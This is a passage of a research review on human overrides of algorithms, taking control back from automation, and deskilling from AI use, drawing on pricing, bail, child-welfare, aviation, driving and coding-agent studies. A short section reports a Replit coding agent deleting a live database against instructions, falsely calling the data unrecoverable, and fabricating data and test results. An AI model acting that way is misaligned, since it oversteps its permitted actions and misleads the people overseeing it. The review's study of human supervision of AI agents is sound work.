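A later experiment had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants at a spare parts chain raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. These merchants changed the demand forecast, which an algorithm then used to calculate stock levels. In the earlier experiment, merchants replaced the tool's decision itself. Correcting the input may work better because people add what they know and leave the calculation to the machine. But neither experiment compared the two kinds of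 override directly, and the tools and products may have differed in other ways.

The forecasts in the second experiment also support the explanation about new products. For growth products, the merchants' adjustments reduced the average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35 on a scaled measure. For established products, the error hardly changed, from 2.26 to 2.25.

In their appendix, Kesavan and colleagues derive a condition for forecasts that resembles the break-even test. If the algorithm's error is ε and the merchant's adjustment is η, the adjusted forecast has error ε + η, with variance var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η). When the merchant's average adjustment is close to zero, the forecast improves only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). The adjustments must therefore remove more variance by offsetting the algorithm's errors than they add themselves. In the experiment, they added about 2,361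 units of variance and removed about 4,130.

A merchant can know something useful and still make a forecast worse by adjusting it too much. If the algorithm predicts sales of 100 and actual sales are 110, raising the forecast to 115 cuts the error from 10 to 5. Raising it to 130 increases the error to 20, even though the merchant was right that the forecast was too low.

### Zalando's prices

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two much larger experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Every week, an algorithm there sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends in one part of the range, can override it with a deeper discount, but their discount applies in every country.

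For the first experiment, Zalando used its own forecasts to rank the managers' proposed overrides by their expected effect on the profit margin. Within the lower half of the ranking, which covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries, it blocked the overrides for randomly chosen groups of products for 15 days. The managers did not know about the experiment. Blocking raised prices by about 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. That percentage is large partly because the products earned little to begin with. Without the blocking, one half of the sample would have lost money on average.

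The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides for 13 days, whatever their predicted quality. Among the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38%. Profit fell by about 13%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. Managers had overridden about 7% of the prices, so total revenue fell by only 3.7%, which was not statistically significant.

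Huelden and colleagues then divided the overrides by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit on those products by 32%, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise it by about 10%. The second result was not significant by itself, but it agrees with the first experiment, which tested only overrides from the lower half of the ranking and found a clear gain from blocking them.

Huelden and colleagues suggest that managers can beat an algorithm with far more data because they can make larger price changes. Zalando limits the algorithm's weekly price changes in case a forecast is badly wrong, but a manager who has good reason to expect a style to go out of fashion can exceed that limit. They suggest that harmful overrides come from overconfidence and from using one discount for countries where demand differs. The experiments confirmed that blocking overrides made discounts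 vary more between countries, but did not test the rest of the explanation.

Two weeks is also a short time in fashion. If blocking a discount left Zalando with winter coats that it had to sell more cheaply in March, the experiments did not measure that loss. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, although a company has little obvious reason to want a wrong answer about its own prices.

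### Why some people override better than others

Managers at Zalando had to judge fashion, where expertise plausibly helps, whereas bail judges have to predict how strangers will behave. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city. The law there directs judges to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) low. Before each decision, the judge receives risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, and is free to ignore the recommendation. In 37,855 cases, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

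Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct even without any skill at predicting it. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Measuring whether overrides improve results requires an estimate of what detained defendants would have done after release. The court assigned cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how such defendants behave after release. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who released all such defendants.

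Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

These judges had the algorithm's advice, and the city never let the algorithm decide alone, so the comparison rests on an estimate rather than a trial of automatic bail. The advice also influences judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a recommendation shields judges from blame. Judges who had never seen a recommendation might therefore have made different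 mistakes from those who overrode one.

The law in this city does not allow judges to weigh aims other than preventing misconduct at this stage, so they may not accept a slightly higher risk in order to release a mother to look after her children. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which suggests that other aims do not explain the findings. If some judges do pursue other aims, the study still shows that they fall short of the one the law gives them.

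The better judges overrode the algorithm no more often than the worse ones, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar experience on the bench, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

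Old habits can also lead people to make bad overrides. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, which introduced a tool that recommended prices. A pilot in 2008 had raised revenue by almost 6%, but managers often ignored the tool after its full launch in 2010. They were more likely to override it when stock was selling slowly, because their old method had focused on clearing stock, while the tool aimed to maximise revenue.

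Zara then showed managers the tool's revenue forecast, which had no significant effect on its own. When Zara added a reference point that made the forecast easier to interpret, managers of franchise stores followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, from a baseline of 46.4%, and revenue rose. How often people make bad overrides therefore depends partly on what they can see when they decide.

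### When the machine is faulty

All these algorithms were working as designed, which favours the machine in the comparison. A fault in a child-welfare system showed what people do when an algorithm malfunctions. Workers at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher.

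A software fault sometimes made the tool read zeros instead of the family's real history and display the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been right, since social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

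Workers were not as good at spotting scores that were too high. When a mistaken score called for an investigation, they overrode it 43% of the time, only somewhat more often than the 34% for all scores that called for one. Overriding a correct score was not always an error, however, because a worker may have good reason not to investigate a high-risk family, for example if another investigation has just ended.

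De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they could still hear the call and look up the original records, which gave them information the fault had not affected. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study looked back at past decisions, so it cannot separate these explanations or show whether workers hired later would do as well. Bail judges also had extra information, and most used it badly, but they were overriding a tool that was giving sound advice.

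### Keeping the good overrides

Under selective override, a company or court accepts only the overrides that are likely to help. In the invented example with a 5% error rate, the person made 30 good overrides and 38 bad ones, a net loss of 8. If a filter accepts 80% of the good overrides and 30% of the bad ones, 24 good and about 11 bad remain, a net gain of roughly 13. A filter that accepts half of each only reduces the loss to 4. If a bad override does as much harm as an uncorrected error, the filter produces a net gain only when it accepts good overrides at more than about 1.27 times the rate of bad ones (38 divided by 30).

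One way to filter overrides is to allow them only for certain kinds of choice. In the spare parts experiment, the top-earning fifth of products produced 97% of the benefit from merchants' adjustments, while adjustments to some low-margin products reduced profits. The appendix figures imply that the retailer could have gained about 10% more by ignoring adjustments to the groups of products where they did harm. But that estimate depends on choosing the groups after the results were known, so the gain on new products would probably be smaller.

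A court could instead give the power to override to the judges who use it well. The bail study shows that such judges exist, but its estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them. A judge who hears a few hundred cases can look skilled by luck. The survey answers are more useful to a court because they suggest what it could teach all its judges to consider.

Zalando's filter checks each override separately. It adds little work because it uses forecasts the company already makes, and the second experiment suggests that it can identify overrides worth keeping. However, the same forecasts produced the algorithm's price, so if they are wrong about a new fashion, the filter may reject the override of a manager who noticed the error. In Allegheny County, a filter based on the displayed score would have blocked many of the workers' best decisions, which looked unreasonable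 only because the score was wrong.

A filter therefore works best when it has information that the machine did not use. Without such information, it is safer to slow down a doubtful override than to block it. Allegheny County's rule slowed overrides by requiring a supervisor's approval. Zalando's experiments set a hard limit, which is easier to justify for pricing clothes than for handling reports about children.

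### What is missing for AI agents

None of these field studies involved an AI agent, and most of the numbers needed for the break-even test are missing. The best available figure for h comes from the paid testers who refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, but Anthropic did not report how often they refused safe ones. If ten of every 10,000 commands are dangerous and reading each prompt takes five seconds, a developer who refuses 13.6% of the dangerous commands spends about 14 hours reading 10,000 prompts to stop one or two of them. Even if the developer never refused a safe command, the reading would be worthwhile only if each dangerous command stopped would have done damage equivalent to at least ten hours of work. Deleting a company's database would easily do that much damage, unlike deleting a folder that has a backup.

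An agent's steps also depend on each other, which makes B and C hard to define. If a developer refuses a correct command, the agent may easily find another route, or it may build the next 20 steps on a worse plan. It may also respond to the refusal of a dangerous command by trying something equally dangerous. Researchers would have to compare the results of whole tasks instead of adding up the effects of single steps.

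Selective override is also harder for agents. Zalando could predict the profit margin at two prices, but no similar figure exists for most commands. A second AI model could judge whether a person's override was sensible, but it might share the first model's blind spots. A new version of the agent could also make a different number and kind of errors, so a filter tuned on the old version might start to block the wrong overrides.

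Overrides can be easier to test with software agents than in bail cases, where nobody can both detain and release the same defendant. A developer can copy a project, let the agent follow its own choice in one copy and the person's choice in the other, and compare the results. Repeating this over many tasks would show how often overrides help and how much difference they make. The method would not work for an email to a supplier, because the outcome depends on the supplier's response, which is outside the copy.

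## Whether people can take over in time

Zalando's managers had days to decide whether a price was wrong, but a pilot or driver may have only seconds to make the right decision before a crash.

### Four steps of a takeover

To take over from a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then do it. The four steps together must take less time than the situation allows.

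People struggle to notice a problem when the machine hides it, as the autopilot did when the China Airlines 747 lost engine power over the Pacific. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until they are out of control. She wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual trends as well as correct them, and to fail obviously.

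A person may also notice what the machine is doing and misunderstand it. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley distinguishes detecting a failure from understanding the state of the system, and she lists the 1992 crash of an A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example of misunderstanding. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 145 knots would have been about 850 feet a minute. Pilots who make this mistake expect the aircraft to descend, so the descent itself does not alert them.

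A crew that understands the problem may still take too long to decide what to do, as with an engine failure just before V1. People may also be unable to carry out their decision, as when the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 could not turn the trim wheel.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Something unusual is probably wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But an operator who only monitors gets little practice and does not follow the process closely.

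Skill can fade over months or years, but an operator can lose track of a plant's current state much faster. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up predictions and decisions to use later, which are more useful in an emergency than a list of readings. Someone who has to take over an automatic plant at once has no time for this and must act on very little information.

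Telling operators to watch more carefully does not solve the problem, because even motivated people lose concentration within about half an hour when little happens. Bainbridge pointed out that alarms can replace human monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Checking a computer's decisions can also add to operators' work. In one study that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because operators had to check it while still making every decision themselves.

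Taking control can also make a fault harder to diagnose. If an operator who is out of practice adjusts a valve and the temperature swings, the cause could be the original fault or a clumsy adjustment. The operator has to wait to find out which, and then correct any mistakes while still dealing with the fault.

Automation can make each failure more dangerous and still improve safety overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manually controlled plant has ten dangerous faults a year and its operators mishandle 10% of them, causing one accident a year. Automation reduces the faults to two, but the operators, now out of the loop, mishandle 40%, so the plant has 0.8 accidents a year. With three faults, it would have 1.2. Bainbridge's argument is therefore a reason not to assume that operators will handle faults as well after automation as before, rather than a reason to keep a plant manual.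 She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Experiments on automation failure

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and then made it fail. After the failure, people with low awareness of the situation took longer to decide. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had stopped working out decisions for themselves and were processing information passively.

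Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. In two ten-minute trials, the automation stopped three times at random moments and left the student in manual control for a minute. In two other trials, the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students about the state of the task.

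Students recovered more slowly, and dealt with fewer boxes by hand, after queuing boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought these students had been concentrating on future boxes and neglecting the present. Students recovered better when they had been helping to carry out the task, for example by selecting boxes one at a time.

Students understood the task better, however, when the computer chose the strategy or helped to choose it, probably because they had more time to look at the screen. In one arrangement where the computer chose among strategies and processed a queue of boxes, students understood the task relatively well but recovered poorly. Evidently, a person who knows what is happening may still recover poorly if they are out of the habit of acting on it.

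The review whose conclusions Jamieson and Skraaning disputed covered 18 experiments. For each experiment, the reviewers ranked the arrangements from least to most automated and correlated this order with how well people performed. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell. The average was 0.51 for routine work, based on 16 experiments, and −0.34 for manual work after the automation failed, based on nine. The reviewers found no level of automation that improved routine work without making performance after a failure somewhat worse.

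Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when the machine began to choose actions as well as analyse information. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. At least two of the six did not measure performance after a failure, so the second figure comes from at most four experiments. It still fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because a person who still chooses each action cannot become entirely passive. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about complex workplaces stem partly from their view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable.

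### Handing a car back to its driver

Drivers face this problem with much less training than pilots or plant operators. With Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. With Level 3, drivers may do something else but must take over when the car signals them to.

de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, cite a review of 129 experiments that measured how quickly drivers take over from Level 3 systems. Such experiments show that some drivers fail to regain control in time. Early studies also found that mistakes were common when drivers had little notice. Researchers typically discuss giving drivers 10 to 30 seconds.

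A car can give that much notice only if it detects the problem in advance, and it gives none if it does not detect its own failure. The Mercedes-Benz Level 3 system that de Winter and colleagues describe gives ten seconds' notice, and works only on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. At 130 kilometres an hour it would cover 361 metres, so its sensors and software would have to detect the problem more than twice as far ahead.

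Reliable automation may also make drivers slower to respond. In an experiment that de Winter and colleagues cite, drivers whose automation had always worked braked later in an emergency than both manual drivers and drivers whose automation had worked only half the time. This fits Bainbridge's view that the best automatic systems prepare people least for a failure.

Drivers do not always stop paying attention, however. De Winter and colleagues point to studies in which automation improved drivers' awareness of the road. Not having to steer can have this effect when drivers have a reason to stay attentive. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report mixed findings on partial automation in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Designers therefore cannot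 rely on the driver to be watching when the automation fails.

### Sharing the steering wheel

Level 2 and Level 3 systems use traded control, in which the person and the machine do the same task at different times. Under shared control, they do it at the same time. For example, a motor can apply gentle forces to the steering wheel, and the driver can follow or resist them. Because the driver is already steering, they do not have to take over if the machine makes a mistake.

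In a paper that De Winter and colleagues wrote as a debate, Abbink argues for shared control wherever drivers remain responsible for what the car does, because they can feel through the wheel what the machine is about to do and correct it without switching it off. This helps them learn its limits and stay involved. He cites a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Every driver using full automation ran off the road, while those with shared control stayed in their lane.

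De Winter replies that a complete failure just before a curve, with a driver who does not expect it, is rare. He also thinks that shared control achieves little in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers were on average 23 centimetres from the centre of a wide lane without help and 14 to 16 centimetres with it. On a narrow road in another study, the distance fell from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. Automation alone can keep the car closer to the centre. Abbink would reply that shared control is meant to keep the driver involved, so accuracy in normal driving is a poor test of it.

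Drivers may also use the help to go faster. In the study on the narrow road, average speed rose from 105.7 to 113.3 kilometres an hour. That increase adds about 15% to the car's energy in a crash, which could easily outweigh a gain of 1.3 centimetres. The researchers prevented the increase by weakening the forces on the wheel above a set speed.

Other drawbacks come from the forces on the wheel. If the car is steering to stay in its lane and the driver tries to overtake, the wheel pushes against the driver. When the forces are faint, the driver may not be able to tell whether the system is on. Drivers can also keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else. On a test track, Petermeijer and colleagues had a car steer uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control switched the automation off, while those with shared control steered against it. The drivers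 preferred shared control, although they had to push against the wheel.

De Winter's best evidence concerns emergency steering. In a simulator, a car had to avoid a pedestrian, and the experimenters sometimes programmed it to steer into oncoming traffic instead. From the results, de Winter calculates the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation were right in 99% of them. Full automation would cause 10, shared control with strong forces 55 and shared control with weak forces 228. The automation is wrong in only 10 of the emergencies, so at least 45 of the 55 collisions must happen when it steers correctly and the driver does not follow it.

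The automated version disconnected the steering wheel, so the experiment does not show that drivers can take over in time. It is evidence for giving the machine final control in a short emergency, when nobody could take over anyway. It has little bearing on a long drive in which the machine may occasionally misread the road.

Petermeijer tries to reconcile the two positions by basing the choice on how much notice the machine can give. On a motorway, where a car can often predict when it will reach its limits, he prefers traded control. In a city, where nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have, he wants drivers to share control or at least keep their hands near the wheel. This seems right, though his graph of it is a hypothesis. Researchers have rarely compared the two designs directly, and a fair comparison would need the same underlying automation for both.

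### When to take over from an AI agent

An AI agent may work on a project for hours, so its supervisor often has to decide when to take over without being prompted by an alarm or request. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this decision. In the model, either the agent runs the project alone or a person directs it with the AI's help.

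The model assumes that errors come in clusters. For instance, a coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result may then cause another wrong diagnosis. In simplified form, the rate at which errors occur at time t is

λ(t) = μ + (1 − e) × Σ φ(t − s)

Here μ is a constant background rate and e is the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1. The sum runs over all earlier errors, each at its own time s, and φ is the extra risk from each error, which shrinks over time. The full model separates false beliefs about the project from invalid actions, and either kind can lead to more of both. Checking reduces the extra risk but not the background rate. When the agent works alone, a small automatic safeguard replaces the person's checking.

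While in charge, the person chooses how much to do, how carefully to check and how urgently to hand the project back to the agent. While the agent is in charge, the person chooses only how urgently to take over. The model rewards progress and final quality, and penalizes human work, checking, the agent's operation, unstable progress and every handover.

The supervisor sets a rate of switching, so the exact moment of each switch is random. At a rate of two switches an hour, the average wait is half an hour and the chance of a takeover within ten minutes is about 28%. Yan and colleagues exclude emergency stops from their model and say that critical errors may need an immediate override. The model therefore deals with when to supervise an agent more closely, and does not show whether anyone could stop a dangerous command in time.

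In simulations, a program that learned when to switch control between a person and an agent did better than leaving either in charge throughout. On the model's combined score, where higher is better, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in charge throughout. When the person was in charge at the start, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in charge. Constant human control gave the best final quality but had the highest cost.

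The best amount of supervision depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent was in charge at the start, the person controlled the project 46.4% of the time. Halving the tendency of errors to cause further errors reduced the person's share to 0.9%, and raising that tendency by half increased the share to 73.6%. Raising the fixed cost of human time from 75% to 125% of its original value reduced the share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A company that misjudged either quantity could end up with far too much supervision or almost none.

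Yan and colleagues have some evidence that errors cluster. They labelled errors in recorded sessions of coding agents and tested predictions on 78 sessions, containing 52 errors, that they had not used to fit the model. Including earlier errors in the model made the observed timing roughly 1.2 times as likely per error, on average. It also improved predictions in a second set of 9,017 decisions by agents. But Yan and colleagues call the analyses exploratory and the labels provisional. Errors can also cluster because part of a task is hard, without one error causing the next. In that case, checking the first error would do less to prevent the second than the model assumes.

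The effect of supervision is untested. The model assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly, although a false belief may not show up in the agent's log until much later. It also assumes that the person is fully effective immediately after taking over, and it applies the same penalty for a takeover whether the agent has worked alone for a minute or a day. This leaves out Bainbridge's point that people need time to understand the current state of a process. A more realistic penalty would grow with the work the person had not followed, which would favour taking over earlier or keeping up with the work throughout.

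### Tasks that can wait

The time a person needs to catch up matters less if the process can be stopped in the meantime. Bainbridge therefore recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to stay under control, so its crew must work out the problem while flying it.

Many tasks that people give to AI agents can wait. A developer can stop a coding agent that works on a separate copy of a project, spend an hour reading what it has done and then let it continue. The only urgent part is noticing a problem, because the agent may do damage before anyone stops it. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, and then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Yan and colleagues note that the agent had already fabricated data and test results, which would have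 been a good reason to pause it.

A pause can be harmful if it comes halfway through a step. An agent that stops while moving customer records to a new database may leave some in the old database and some in the new one, and a stopped trading agent still holds investments that may lose value. Designers can reduce the danger by dividing the work into batches, with safe stopping points between them, or by having the machine reach a safe state before it stops. For example, a car that pulls over before stopping is much safer than one that stops in the middle of a motorway.

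Where a process cannot stop, the right arrangement depends on how quickly a failure develops. Bainbridge thought that operators could handle a shutdown if the process could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. If they had less time, well-practised responses might stabilise it long enough for them to think. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

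## What delegation does to skill

Someone who takes over from a machine has to be able to do its job, and Bainbridge expected operators to lose that ability when they stopped practising. People who start work after the machine arrives may never learn the skill. Experienced people may keep their manual skills but lose the judgement they need to tell when the machine has gone wrong.

### Losing a skill

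During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days but not others, so their doctors still did many colonoscopies without help. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

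The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, about as often as before.

However, the doctors' working conditions changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been less thorough, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with the AI on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain the difference. Since the software is supposed to raise detection, the low figure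 suggests that something besides unaided skill had changed.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did almost as many unaided colonoscopies in the second period as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. If so, the doctors may have changed their habits without losing any ability, and the change might be easy to reverse.

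A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the successive phases. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started.

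Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect on their attention could have worn off. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. And the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. Their results also don't rule out a modest decline, since their odds of finding a polyp in the last phase could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than in the first.

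Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they began to use AI. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal", but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. There is therefore little evidence that experienced doctors lose a skill by delegating part of it.

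### Never learning it

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial on learning with 52 programmers who wrote Python code every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

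The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, which supported the research, gives a slightly larger gap, with average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without.) They were also not significantly faster (about 23 minutes compared with 25). The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them alone. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works.

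Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
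| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the work scored about as well as those without it, or better. But the groups were very small and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions.

Random assignment makes the main result more reliable, but the result covers an hour's work with an unfamiliar library that the participants might never need again. They received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn. The groups also differed slightly at the start, as six people in the group without AI and three in the group with it had full marks on an earlier test of similar programming concepts. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do whole tasks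 to impair learning more than a chat assistant does, but they did not test such an agent.

Two other studies suggest that the way people use AI matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final test, but because participants chose whether to ask, the weaker ones may have asked more.

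*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The paper attributes this to the contests selecting people who use AI to supplement their practice.

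Training with AI may even improve skill in some kinds of work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, although the study included only six doctors. The software points out a growth while the trainee is looking at it, which may teach them what to look for, whereas a programmer who pastes in a finished solution doesn't get that kind of instruction.

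Nobody knows how these effects add up over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the largest datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but do not measure learning, while the experiments that measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

### Losing the judgement to supervise

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether pilots had kept the mental skills of flying as well as the physical ones. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with nearly 18,000 flying hours each on average, used different amounts of automation to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away) in a NASA simulator.

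Most of the 16 pilots could still fly well by hand. Only two practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director is a display that tells pilots which control movements to make), yet the group made few serious errors when they had to fly without both. During the missed approach, they failed to meet only two of 32 assigned speeds this way, compared with 12 of 32 when they steered by hand but left the flight director and automatic throttle on. Partial automation may therefore have been harder to manage than none.

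The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route and selects the next leg. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, a task Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

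The experimenters also introduced false instrument readings and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, which were working. Those five and seven others strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed indicator gave false readings, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and eight of the 16 set it off at least four times.

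To supervise an autopilot, a pilot has to know where the aircraft should be and compare instruments when one looks odd. If these skills fade, pilots may still be able to take the controls but be poor at judging when to do so.

The experiment does not show that these pilots had once been better, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same people and no comparison group that had flown with less automation. They also chose an airport most of the pilots had never flown to, and told the copilot not to point out mistakes, although a real copilot would. Some of the missing evidence comes from an older study they cite. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated.

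Airline pilots fly constantly, so they could keep the mental skills of flying by following what the automation does. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). These pilots may have stopped following the computer's work years ago and lost the skill, or they may have been more distractible to begin with.

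### When a lost skill matters

A defender of delegation can reply that a lost skill matters only if someone will have to fall back on it. Few programmers could write a large program in processor instructions, and hardly anyone minds, because compilers generate the instructions for them. If a compiler has a fault, programmers can usually rewrite the affected code or use a different version of the compiler until a specialist fixes it. Some people still need to know machine code, but they don't have to be present when the fault appears.

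Pilots cannot wait for a specialist when automation fails in flight. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to take over at once. The need for a fallback is therefore a reason for pilots to keep practicing manual flying, even if they rarely need it.

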